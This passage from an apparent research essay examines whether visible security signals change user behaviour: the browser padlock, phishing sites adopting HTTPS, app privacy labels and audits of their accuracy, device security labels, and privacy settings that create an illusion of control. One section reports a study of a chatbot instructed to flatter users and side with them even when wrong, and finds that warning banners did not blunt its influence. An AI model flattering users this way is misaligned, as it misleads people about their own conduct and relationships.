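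Finally, a full-page browser warning replaced the login page and advised against continuing. Of the 57 participants, 27 stopped. Among those using their own accounts, 14 of 22 stopped, compared with 13 of 35 role players. The researchers could not compare the three signs directly, because everyone saw them in the same order and may have grown more suspicious. One participant said he ignored the warning because he then saw the correct picture, a control meant to reassure customers.

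Most of the participants were students, and a result of 0 out of 63 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Even so, the rate is far lower than in the survey, where most of those who noticed a missing padlock said they would abandon the order.

Google later ran a far larger test on a related indicator, the company name that browsers used to display beside the padlock for some sites. These sites had bought a more expensive "extended validation" certificate, for which the certification authority also checks the company's legal identity. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name for a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations.

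Thompson, Shelton and colleagues found almost no change in behaviour. Users in both groups submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 visits to these pages. Any fall was probably no more than 0.3 forms, whereas the trust seal in Özpolat's large trial added 1.8 sales per 100 carts. Users also accepted Chrome's offers to fill in card details about equally often and stayed on the pages about as long. People who saw the name opened the browser's information panel more often, on 0.25% of page loads against 0.02%, but many of those clicks may have been accidental. One of the 20 most popular sites lost more visits than chance would explain, although the researchers could not adjust that figure for how much each person browsed.

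Both groups in this experiment saw the padlock, so it tested only the effect of the company name. In a survey by the same researchers, 16% to 35% of participants, depending on the group, cited an HTTPS sign such as the padlock as a reason they felt comfortable with a login page. At most 2% cited the company name. The padlock could therefore have an effect that the company name lacked.

### Why the answers and the actions differ

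A survey that asks whether a shop seems secure prompts people to look for evidence, and the padlock is easy to find. Schechter's participants, by contrast, were trying to look up a balance or a date. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues list this prompting as a limit of their study. They suspect that people who are really browsing seldom think about the lock or make any conscious decision about trust. The survey also offered nothing to buy, so participants lost nothing by abandoning the order. Real shoppers want the goods, so V in the adoption rule is larger for them.

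Noticing that something is missing is also harder than noticing something new. A user who logs in to the same bank every week expects the page to be safe and has no reason to check a corner of the screen. Participants did not have to look for the full-page warning, because it blocked the task.

Part of the gap may come from how familiar the site was, not from the use of a survey. Google's participants judged a shop they had never seen, while Schechter's used a bank they already knew. Özpolat's seals worked for small retailers and new customers but had little effect elsewhere, so the padlock may also matter more at an unfamiliar site. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a phishing experiment consistent with this, in which more people clicked links or entered passwords when the site had HTTPS indicators. The survey's 24-point drop probably far overstates lost sales, but the bank study doesn't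 show that an unknown shop would lose none.

### Phishing sites get the padlock too

Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords and card numbers, so their operators have the most to gain when users misread a sign of safety. PhishLabs, a security company, examined 54,631 phishing sites for APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* and found that almost a quarter used HTTPS, up from less than 3% a year before. The share was 49% by the third quarter of 2018, according to Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*, and just under 74% at the end of 2019, according to PhishLabs' *Abuse of HTTPS on nearly three fourths of all phishing sites*. PhishLabs counted four in five in the third quarter of 2020.

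Phishers began to encrypt their sites partly because of cost. Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites* notes that certificates were an expense for criminals until several services began to give them away. Criminals also hack honest websites and use the certificates already there. From January 2017, Chrome and Firefox also warned users about password forms on unencrypted pages, which gave phishers a new reason to encrypt theirs. According to Paganini's report for the website Security Affairs, the internet services company Netcraft noted the shift to encryption at the time but did not settle on a cause.

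Like TRUSTe's seal, the padlock became no more common among honest sites than among dishonest ones. PhishLabs reports that by the third quarter of 2020, HTTPS was more common among phishing sites than among websites in general, so a padlock gave a careful user no reason to think a site more honest. The certification authorities were certifying exactly what they said they were, so lax certification was not to blame this time.

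### Why Chrome dropped it

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned the public about this in 2019, advising people not to trust a site "just because it has a lock icon", as quoted in iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. Google announced the padlock's removal in May 2023. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gives the survey's 11% as one reason and adds that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. By then, over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows also used HTTPS, so the icon did very little to distinguish one site from another.

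Chrome 117 replaced the padlock with a neutral icon in September 2023. The lock remains in the panel that the new icon opens, next to the connection information. On iPhones, where users could not tap the lock, Google removed it without a replacement.

When von Zezschwitz and his colleagues surveyed people on where they would click to learn more about a shop, 50% clicked the padlock and 40% the neutral icon. But live behavior again differed from the survey. When Google tried the neutral icon on some users in 2021, they opened the panel more often than users with the padlock, and Google saw no sign of confusion.

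No one appears to have published a measurement of how the padlock's removal affected purchases or phishing losses after September 2023. Retailers would probably have noticed if orders at unfamiliar shops had fallen from 74% to 53%, as people's answers suggested, but their silence is weak evidence that orders did not fall that much. In *SSL?! What on earth is that?* (2024), 30 people using Chrome on Android visited a banking site and a government site and tried to tell which was fake, and none succeeded. The test did not compare the padlock with the new icon, so it cannot show whether the change made people safer.

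### How encryption spread

The padlock did little to help people choose between sites, but the sites became much safer against eavesdropping. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015, which removed most of the cost for site owners. Google had announced in 2014 that its search engine would rank encrypted sites slightly higher, though it said the change affected fewer than 1% of searches. Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) announced that from January 2017 Chrome would label unencrypted (HTTP) pages that collected passwords or card numbers as not secure. Chrome extended the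 "Not secure" label to all HTTP pages in 2018.

The three changes overlapped and no one assigned them to sites at random, so we cannot tell from the timing how much each contributed. HTTPS was already growing before the labels appeared, so the labels cannot have started the rise. The search change was probably the weakest of the three because it affected few searches, although site owners who worried about their rankings may have reacted more strongly than it warranted.

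The sites that still lacked HTTPS after 2020 offer better evidence. Many were at private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. The people who run these sites cannot easily get a trusted certificate, because no one owns a private address and many networks use the same one. Labels could therefore do little to make them switch. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share in Chrome on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.

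Other sites used HTTP only for an instant before redirecting visitors to an encrypted page. Their owners could have gotten a free certificate, but the "Not secure" label never had time to appear. Thompson, Acer and colleagues found that the owners had often given the problem no attention. This suggests that free certificates and visible labels worked best together, though that is an inference from the remaining HTTP sites, not a measured effect.

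### Marking the unsafe case

A padlock marks only encrypted sites. Users rarely notice a missing icon, so the owner of an unencrypted site loses little. A "Not secure" label, by contrast, appears on the owner's own pages, where staff, customers and competitors can see it. The label can work even if few visitors change their behaviour, as long as the owner is embarrassed or fears losing some of them. The owner can remove it by installing a certificate, which adds a background control that makes every visitor safer, including those who never look at the address bar.

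The same pressure applies to phishers, who can install certificates as easily as anyone else, so it can spread encryption but cannot make sites trustworthy.

A marketplace for AI agents could copy the approach by marking agents that lack a sandbox instead of giving a badge to those that have one. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed had no publicly documented sandbox, so the mark might put pressure on many developers. But a sandbox is harder to check than encryption. A browser can verify encryption itself on every connection with almost no overhead, while a marketplace would have to inspect a developer's systems or take the developer's word, as TRUSTe did.

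### Chrome's defaults in 2026

*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October that Chrome asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection, instead of relying only on a label. Google first turned this on for the more than one billion people enrolled in an optional security mode. According to the announcement, users may overlook the "Not secure" label, it cannot appear during a quick redirect, and it reaches users only after the data has been exposed.

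The prompt applies to public sites and by default leaves out private addresses. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Chrome asks on the first visit and does not ask again unless the user stays away from the site for at least two weeks. In early data from the rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Keeping the prompt rare should limit habituation, the decline in attention to a message seen many times. Google could keep it rare only because most sites had already moved to HTTPS. In 2015, the same prompt would have interrupted people constantly. The rollout figures do not include how many people turn back after seeing the prompt, and users can still switch it off.

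According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will show a full-page warning from 15 March 2027 on sites whose certificates depend on a certification authority's ECDSA P-256 key. Google is moving the web towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Hardly any visitor could judge what type of key a certificate depends on, and until that date the warning mainly serves as a deadline for site owners. Site owners, including those who run phishing sites, can avoid the warning by getting a new certificate from an authority that uses a different kind of key.

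## Privacy and security labels

The padlock and the "Not secure" label each convey one fact, which the browser checks itself. Buyers often want to know several things that no browser can check, such as what an app does with their location. Privacy and security labels are meant to provide this information. The seller declares the facts, and the store displays them in a standard form, like the nutrition table on a packet of food, so that buyers can compare products.

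Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since 14 December 2020. A developer who submits an update must say which of 32 types of data the app collects, such as precise location or an email address, and for which of six purposes. The store sorts the answers under headings such as "Data Used to Track You" and "Data Linked to You". Google added a Data Safety section to its Play Store in 2022, where developers list the data they collect and the data they share with other companies.

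A trust seal is always good news, because a shop that fails the review displays nothing. When a store requires a label on every product, some of the labels are bad news. In the adoption rule, a label can therefore raise p̂, the buyer's estimate of the chance of harm, as well as lower it. The simple claim that visible controls increase adoption leaves out the possibility that a label raises p̂.

### Paying more for a private shop

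Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, tested whether shoppers would pay more for privacy if they could see it. They used a shopping search engine that rated sites with up to four green boxes, based on the computer-readable privacy policies some sites then published. They asked 48 people in Pittsburgh to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator, expecting the vibrator to raise more privacy concerns. Each item cost about $15. Participants used their own credit cards, received $45, and kept the goods and the change, so a cheaper shop left them with more money. The cheapest shop came first in the results and had no rating. Shops with better ratings followed, and the best-rated one charged around 75 cents more.

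The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 16. One group saw no boxes. The other two saw the boxes, but one read that the boxes rated how accessible each site was for people with poor sight, while the other read that they rated privacy.

| What participants saw | Average price paid, batteries | Average price paid, vibrator |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes | $14.64 | $15.26 |
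| Boxes described as an accessibility rating | $14.69 | $15.30 |
| Boxes described as a privacy rating | $15.23 | $15.88 |

The privacy group paid about 60 cents, or 4%, more for each product. The same boxes had almost no effect when they stood for accessibility, so shoppers were responding to what the rating meant, not just to a reassuring picture. INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011) summarises the journal version, which found a similar pattern. In the privacy group, 47.4% bought their batteries from the highest-rated site, compared with 5.6% of shoppers who saw no boxes.

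The 60 cents doesn't measure how much people value privacy, because the best-rated shop cost less than a dollar extra and participants had no way to show they would pay more than that. The researchers had also screened out the 12.5% of applicants who saw little privacy risk in online shopping, and the participants who saw boxes had a sheet on the desk explaining them. Because everyone had been asked to buy from some shop, the experiment shows that a label can move buyers between sellers, but not that it brings in more buyers.

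The ratings also came from the shops' own published policies. Participants paid extra for a promise, and nobody checked whether the shops kept it.

### Downloads after Apple's labels

Apple's labels offered a test on a much larger scale. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, studied 7,692 popular apps that existed on both iPhones and Android phones in the United States. Only the iPhone version received a label in December 2020 or the months after it, so the Android version of the same app could serve as the comparison. Their estimate of the label's effect is, in essence,

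effect = change in iPhone downloads − change in Android downloads.

If an app's weekly downloads fell by 10% on iPhones while rising by 4% on Android, the method would measure a fall of about 13% relative to Android. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed the app's popularity on both kinds of phone, such as a lockdown or an advertising campaign.

Among apps that had published a label by August 2021, weekly iPhone downloads fell by 14% relative to Android, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15%. The fall in downloads was 11.7% when the researchers included apps that had not yet published a label. Based on the reported statistics, the margin of error on that estimate appears to run from about 2% to 19%, so it is clearer that downloads fell than by how much.

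The losses depended on what the label revealed. Downloads fell about 10 percentage points more for apps that declared collecting data to track people than for apps that did not, whose downloads did not fall significantly. Apps also lost downloads if they collected a lot of data for advertising or analytics, but not if they collected it to make the app work. In a smaller sample of apps available in ten countries, the apps that collected the least data seemed to gain downloads. Popular and long-established apps lost less, probably because users had no good substitute. *I would not install an app with this label* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2024) also stresses that labels can affect people's choices when a suitable alternative exists.

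A fall in downloads can be a good result for the user. In the earlier example, a task is worth $20, takes $2 of effort, and carries a possible loss of $1,000. A person who puts the chance of harm at 1% expects to gain $8 and goes ahead. If an accurate label shows that the chance is 3%, the same person expects to lose $12 and declines. A company that judged its visible controls only by uptake would count this label as a failure, even though it helped the customer avoid a bad bargain.

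#### Other explanations for the fall

In April 2021, midway through the period Bian and colleagues studied, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users. According to *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022), early data suggested that 60% to 95% of users refused, and marketing companies reportedly moved money from iPhone to Android advertising. If so, apps that rely on ads to find new users would have lost iPhone downloads relative to Android, and the apps that tracked people most might have lost the most. Apple's tracking prompt could therefore produce much the same pattern as the labels.

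The timing suggests that the tracking prompt was not the whole cause. Most apps published their labels in December 2020 or early 2021, and the gap between the two versions opened in the week that an app's label appeared. The gap then kept widening. Bian and colleagues attribute this to growing awareness of the labels, but the tracking prompt could also explain some of it.

A label usually appeared together with an app update, so the update itself might have discouraged downloads. The researchers repeated the analysis with updates from the previous two years, before labels existed, and found no effect. Leaving out the Christmas weeks made little difference to the results. The download figures are estimates by an analytics company, Sensor Tower, based partly on each app's position in the store's rankings.

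Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found a much weaker response. They tracked the 100 highest-ranked iPhone apps in each of 22 categories from November 2020 to June 2021 and compared each app's rank before and after its label appeared. Free apps that declared tracking data fell 0.49% in rank. Paid apps showed no significant change, and in some categories, such as sports, apps that declared tracking rose. These figures are not directly comparable with a 14% fall in downloads, because a ranking measures an app against its rivals. If labels had reduced demand for every app equally, no app's rank would have changed. The study also has no Android comparison.

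One of their results casts doubt on whether users read the labels closely. Free apps that declared data "not linked" to the user, the mildest of the three headings, fell 0.46% in the rankings, almost as much as those that declared tracking. Either users reacted more to the presence of a list than to its contents, or something else at about the same time affected the rankings.

### Do the labels match the apps?

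A label can help buyers only if it is true. Outsiders can check an app's label by running the app and recording what it sends. Kollnig and colleagues did this with nearly 1,700 iPhone apps, looking for code and network addresses that belong to known tracking companies. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the data the apps sent and its likely purpose. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) ran almost 5,000 Android apps and logged what they sent and what they read from the phone.

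Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2025), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, used records from a company that buys advertising space to see whether apps passed on the phone's advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same person in different apps. Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, used a language model to extract developers' claims from their privacy policies and compared those claims with the labels, without running the apps.

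| Audit | Store | Apps compared | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kollnig and colleagues | Apple | The 22.2% of apps that claimed to collect no data | 80.2% contained tracking code; 68.6% contacted a tracking company at first launch |
| Xiao and colleagues | Apple | 5,102 | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Google | Almost 5,000 | 81% |
| Kesler and colleagues | Both | 852 | 17% at Apple and 33% at Google, for the advertising ID alone |
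| Khatun and colleagues | Google | 6,051 | Over 90%, against the developers' own policies |

None of these figures measures the rate of false labels across a whole store. Xiao and colleagues chose apps that already looked suspicious, for instance because their labels and privacy policies disagreed. Arkalakis and colleagues counted some data that Google's rules do not require developers to declare, such as data that an app reads but never sends. Their figure for undeclared sharing, 43.1% of apps, avoids that problem because it is based on network traffic.

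The figure of over 90% is the weakest. Khatun and colleagues made 28 comparisons for each app, one for collection and one for sharing in each of 14 data categories. If the language model had misread 5% of these comparisons at random, about three-quarters of apps would have shown at least one false mismatch. Their finding that about a third of individual declarations disagreed with the policy is more informative, although it does not show whether the label or the policy was wrong.

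Kesler and colleagues use the narrowest and cleanest measure. They looked for apps that declared no transfer of the advertising ID but were observed sending it. Almost 40% of the 852 apps had this mismatch in at least one of their two versions. About three-quarters of these apps were games, so the rate may be lower for other kinds of app.

Of the 3,423 iPhone apps with inaccurate labels in the Xiao audit, 3,281 had left out data that they collected. Khatun and colleagues also traced most disagreements to items missing from the label. These omissions mislead people who read the labels by making apps look safer than they are.

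### Why declarations drift from the truth

Some developers do not know what their own apps collect. An app usually includes ready-made code from other companies for advertising, analytics or notifications, and the developer has to declare whatever that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined the advice that 18 of these companies gave developers on filling in Apple's label, and found it incomplete, wrong or vague in 14 cases. Code from one company, Flurry, collected precise location in 76 apps, but Flurry's advice did not tell developers to declare location. Khedkar, Schlichtig and colleagues (2026) surveyed 41 Android developers for *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, and note that the size of many apps' code makes accurate reporting hard.

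Developers' ignorance does not explain every discrepancy. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of those they found to the app's own code. Google's rules also do not require developers to declare data they share with a "service provider" working on their behalf, or data the user agreed to share in a pop-up inside the app. A label can therefore follow the rules and still omit sharing that a reader would want to know about.

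A developer who knows the truth may also gain by hiding it. Advertisers pay more to reach a person they can recognise. In the United States, Kesler and colleagues found that the price of an advertisement on an iPhone was 74% higher when it came with the advertising ID. If 60% of an app's advertisements carry the ID, its average price is

0.6 × 1.74 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.44

times what it would earn without any tracking. Averaged over all the apps with false labels, the extra revenue was about 10% in Apple's store and 70% in Google's.

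This calculation compares a developer who tracks people secretly with one who does not track them at all. But a developer could also declare the tracking and still earn the advertising revenue, so a false label gains only the users who would have left after reading a true one. If the estimate by Bian and colleagues is roughly right, those users are a substantial share of new downloads for an app that tracks people. A false label is therefore worth more when users respond more strongly to true ones.

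Checking the labels would reduce that incentive, but Xiao and colleagues report that Apple says it has not verified the information developers provide. TRUSTe, by contrast, claimed to review its members. Outside enforcement may help. Kesler and colleagues found that apps were 4 percentage points more likely to match their labels when serving users in the European Union, where data protection law allows large fines.

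The labels do not seem to have made apps collect much less data, either. Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of the same apps from before and after Apple's changes and found that the average number of tracking libraries (packages of tracking code) fell only from 3.7 to 3.6. When a user refuses tracking, however, the phone itself withholds the advertising ID, so this protection does not depend on the developer's honesty, although some apps turned to other ways of recognising a phone.

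A store for AI agents that asked developers to declare what their agents do with data would face the same problems. Many agents work through other companies' tools, so a developer might know as little about where an email ends up as the app developers knew about Flurry. But the store could run each agent on test accounts and compare its traffic with its label, as these researchers did with apps.

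### Security labels on connected devices

Buyers of an internet-connected camera cannot see whether the manufacturer will keep fixing its security flaws, so several governments have turned to labels. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) measured stated preferences by asking people to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, functions and security label. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They would generally pay most for better functions, but for two of the labels they would pay as much for security.

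When Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer truthfully, the participants still offered significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. Of the improvements, they valued multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, the least, mainly because it was a nuisance to use. It also raises c, the user's effort, most visibly. The amount buyers will pay for a protection is therefore a poor guide to how much it protects them.

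Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels. The lower two rely on the manufacturer's declaration, and the upper two require tests by an independent laboratory. Singapore made the lowest level compulsory for Wi-Fi routers, so makers of the least secure routers cannot opt out. The US Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission set up in 2024, is voluntary but requires laboratory testing. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025.

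### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

Some lawmakers now want warning labels on chatbots. Such a label describes a fault in the product and leaves the user to allow for it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users do so. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

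The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of three banners above the chat, or no banner. The simplest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The next warned that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they thought they had been in the right and whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

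The simplest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its competence by 0.11. People who saw them also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. But neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

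The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in trust in competence. The smaller effects could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 0.2, which is larger than the smallest effect the study was designed to detect. The results for the strongest warning are clearer on willingness to make amends, where an improvement of even 0.1 is unlikely.

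The warnings did little for people who went on to have the conversation. They raised perceived risk a little and may have reduced future use, but the flattery still worked even when a notice about it stayed on the screen throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues offer one explanation: a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, whereas flattery works by making them feel understood, and the warnings left that feeling unchanged. People may also accept that a chatbot can mislead others while doubting that it has misled them. The researchers recommend changing the chatbot itself, for example by having it present other points of view or ask questions before it takes the user's side.

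## Privacy settings and the feeling of control

A privacy label describes what a product does with personal data, but the buyer can only accept or reject the product as it is. A privacy setting lets the user change the product, for example by choosing who sees a post or which apps may read a profile. Settings provide the strongest support for the claim that visible controls increase adoption, because in several experiments people who were given a control went on to click, share or delegate more. But it also matters what they did more of and whether the control made it safer.

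The usual explanation is that when a company offers a setting, users feel in charge, think harm is less likely, and do more. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein compare this with research on seat belts, which save fewer lives than their engineering would predict because wearers tend to drive more recklessly. Economists call this the Peltzman effect.

The extra activity does not always cancel the protection. If a control cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 1% per task, the user would have to hand over three times as many similar tasks before their total expected loss returned to its old level. The user is worse off only if the control protects little or their behaviour changes a lot.

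### Facebook's new settings and a charity's ads

In May 2010, after heavy criticism, Facebook simplified its privacy settings. Users had faced 50 settings with more than 170 options. Now they had one simple control, and a single click stopped outside apps from reading their information. Advertising did not change, and advertisers could still choose their audience and mention details from people's profiles.

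Tucker (2014), in *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, studied the effect of the new settings using an ad test that a US charity happened to be running on the site at the time. The charity, which pays for girls in East Africa to attend high school, aimed its ads at graduates of 20 colleges and fans of 19 celebrities. It randomly varied whether an ad named the college or celebrity or made the same appeal without the name. Over five weeks, the ads reached 1.2 million people and drew 1,995 clicks.

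Before the change, ads that named a college or celebrity did slightly worse than plain ones. Afterwards, people were nearly twice as likely to click on the ads that named one, while the response to plain ads hardly changed. The gain was larger when the ad mentioned something unusual, such as a celebrity with few fans on the site, and among groups who had often used Facebook's opt-outs. In absolute terms the gain was tiny, about 0.02 percentage points on the daily click rate.

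The charity randomised the wording of the ads, but Facebook changed the settings for everyone at once, during a public row. The effect remained after Tucker adjusted for the number of news stories and web searches about Facebook and privacy. The plain ads are a useful check, since a general change of mood about Facebook would probably have affected them too. But the estimate still includes any new trust in the company, and it may not apply to a small firm whose changes never reach the news. A separate online survey, which varied whether people felt in control of their information, showed the same pattern.

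People's response to ads changed, while Facebook's audience and browsing stayed within their normal range. The risk from the ads did not change either. The new settings protected people who used them to block outside apps, but they also made people more comfortable with a use of their data that the settings did not affect.

### Sharing more when in control

Brandimarte and colleagues attribute this kind of spillover to people's tendency to focus on the decision in front of them and neglect what others will do later. Someone who posts a photograph controls whether to share it and often who can see it, but has little control over what those people do with it. A friend may copy it to another site, or an app may use it to target advertising. Similarly, many people feel safer driving than flying because they control the car, although driving is much more dangerous.

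The researchers tested the idea in three experiments with students. In the first, 132 students answered questions for a new campus networking site and could skip any of the 40. Half read that the site would publish every profile. The others read that it would publish a random half of the profiles, which gave them less control over what appeared but also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. The second group answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first.

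One objection is that a lower chance of publication also gives people less reason to answer. But it reduces the benefit and the risk by the same proportion, so if answering takes almost no effort, it should not change which questions are worth answering. Effort does not seem to explain the gap, since both groups wrote about the same amount in reply to the open-ended questions. Choosing which profiles to publish by lottery may also have struck students as odd or careless, making them wary for other reasons.

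The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience by telling some students that only other students would see the site and others that faculty would see it too. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty could read the answers. When publication was certain, the audience made much less difference. The paper calls the remaining difference barely significant, but the test statistic it gives is too small for that. Students who were sure of publication to both groups reported less concern about privacy than those who faced only possible publication to students.

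In the third experiment, 134 students answered ten yes-or-no questions about conduct such as stealing and drug use. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Other groups had to tick a box to allow publication, either one box for all their answers or one for each question. Students who had boxes gave more answers that the researchers were allowed to publish, and students with a box for each question gave the most.

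The controls were real, since leaving a box unticked would have kept the answers private, but every student who saw the single box ticked it. One group also saw boxes for publishing their gender, age and country of birth, which makes a person far easier to identify, and everyone in it ticked those as well.

Disclosure rose in all three experiments, and in each, some students who felt more in control accepted a greater risk of exposure. The researchers did not measure any harm, and they acknowledge that no objective standard shows how much disclosure is too much. In the first experiment, students who felt in control answered about 31% more of the intrusive questions. Unless a setting cut the risk of each answer by about a quarter, it would have left them more exposed than before.

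### Does the control lower perceived risk?

The third experiment can also be used to check whether boxes led people to share more because they felt safer. If so, most of the effect should disappear once the analysis accounts for how concerned students said they were. It shrank by only 12% to 25%, depending on the type of box, so most of it did not pass through reported concern. These figures understate the role of concern, because a short survey question measures it imperfectly.

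Tucker's explanation relies less on risk. People resist messages they find intrusive or coercive, which psychologists call reactance, and feeling in control reduces this resistance. Tucker cites research in which cancer patients were more willing to follow a restrictive treatment when they felt in control of another part of their care. An unusual personal detail makes an ad feel more intrusive, so reactance would explain why ads with such details gained most. On this account, a setting can change behaviour even if the user's estimate of the danger stays the same.

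*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it really did improve their chances. This casts doubt on an effect psychologists have reported since the 1970s, that choosing, for instance picking one's own lottery ticket, makes people feel more likely to win.

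This does not contradict the experiments on disclosure, because those students had a real choice about what to reveal. It suggests that people are harder to fool with a choice that has no effect than psychologists had thought. Overtrust more likely comes from a setting that controls one thing well, which users then assume also protects them against other things.

### Settings that do nothing

Some settings have no effect at all. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, mention the fake buttons at some pedestrian crossings and in some lifts, which do little harm. Facebook's "Friends Only" setting is a more serious example, because the company still shared data with outside apps that a user's friends had installed. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. People who posted more freely because of that setting took on a risk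 they had tried to avoid.

Vaccaro and co-authors first measured the effect of such settings on social media in *The illusion of control* (2018). They gave people a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of posts in their Twitter feed but actually put the posts in random order. People with the slider rated their satisfaction about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people without it. Those with the slider also found ways to explain how posts that did not match their chosen setting fitted it.

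Hsu, Vaccaro and their co-authors later repeated the test with 762 people drawn from a random sample of American households. Each participant browsed a feed for a minute with no setting, a working slider, a fake slider or a button that swapped the first two threads. Having a setting raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points, and the gain was very probably below 0.45. The researchers suspected that their sample and method explained the difference from the original result, so they ran follow-up experiments on 123 Twitter users that copied more of the original design, and again found a small effect.

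In the second study, only 28% of people with the fake slider and 32% of those with the working one used it, and only those who did were likely to be more satisfied. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The researchers found little sign that people enjoyed simply having the option, though they had expected that some might.

Only about a quarter of social media users say they have ever used the controls that filter sensitive content, according to figures from the UK regulator Ofcom cited in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice*. A company that adds settings to reassure customers may do nothing for the rest, except perhaps when the news publicises the settings, as it did for Facebook.

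Both slider experiments measured satisfaction and feelings of control. The stakes were low, and the actual risk did not change. Neither experiment tested whether people with a fake setting went on to use the site more or reveal more about themselves.

### Reassurance without a control

A field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comes closer to a real choice of product. The university offered thousands of students a digital wallet, and Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2017) studied which wallets they picked and how much personal data they gave away in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*. The wallets raised questions about surveillance by companies, the government and the public.

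In one study, students who said they cared about privacy gave up private data quite easily in return for convenience, a small reward or information that was reassuring but irrelevant. The random order of the wallet options also affected which one they adopted, often against their stated preferences. More information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those preferences. *MIS Quarterly* published the study in 2026, and the study's summary still includes the finding on irrelevant reassurance.

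The outcomes here were the product people chose and the data they handed over. Irrelevant information cannot make a wallet more private, so students who relaxed because of it gave up protection and gained no privacy in return. This supports the later part of the explanation, that reassurance leads to less careful behaviour. It does not show that control reassured them, because the reassurance came from information rather than a setting.

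*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), based on an online field experiment, instead attributes seemingly inconsistent privacy choices to uncertainty about the risk. On that view, students who gave up their data may have cared as much as they said, but had no good way to judge what would happen to it. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, because someone who cannot estimate a risk has little to weigh against a reassuring message, even an irrelevant one.

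### When a little control leads to better decisions

The best case for real benefit comes from experiments on forecasting. People often reject a statistical model once they learn it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept such a model if they could change its forecasts.

Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict how the student had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a standardised maths test. They read beforehand that a model making the same predictions was wrong by 17.5 places on average. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was at most $5 in the laboratory and 50 cents online. The researchers randomly varied how far participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose the model's.

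| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory (288 people) | Chose the model, online (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 places on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 5 places on each forecast | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 places on each forecast | not tested | 68% |

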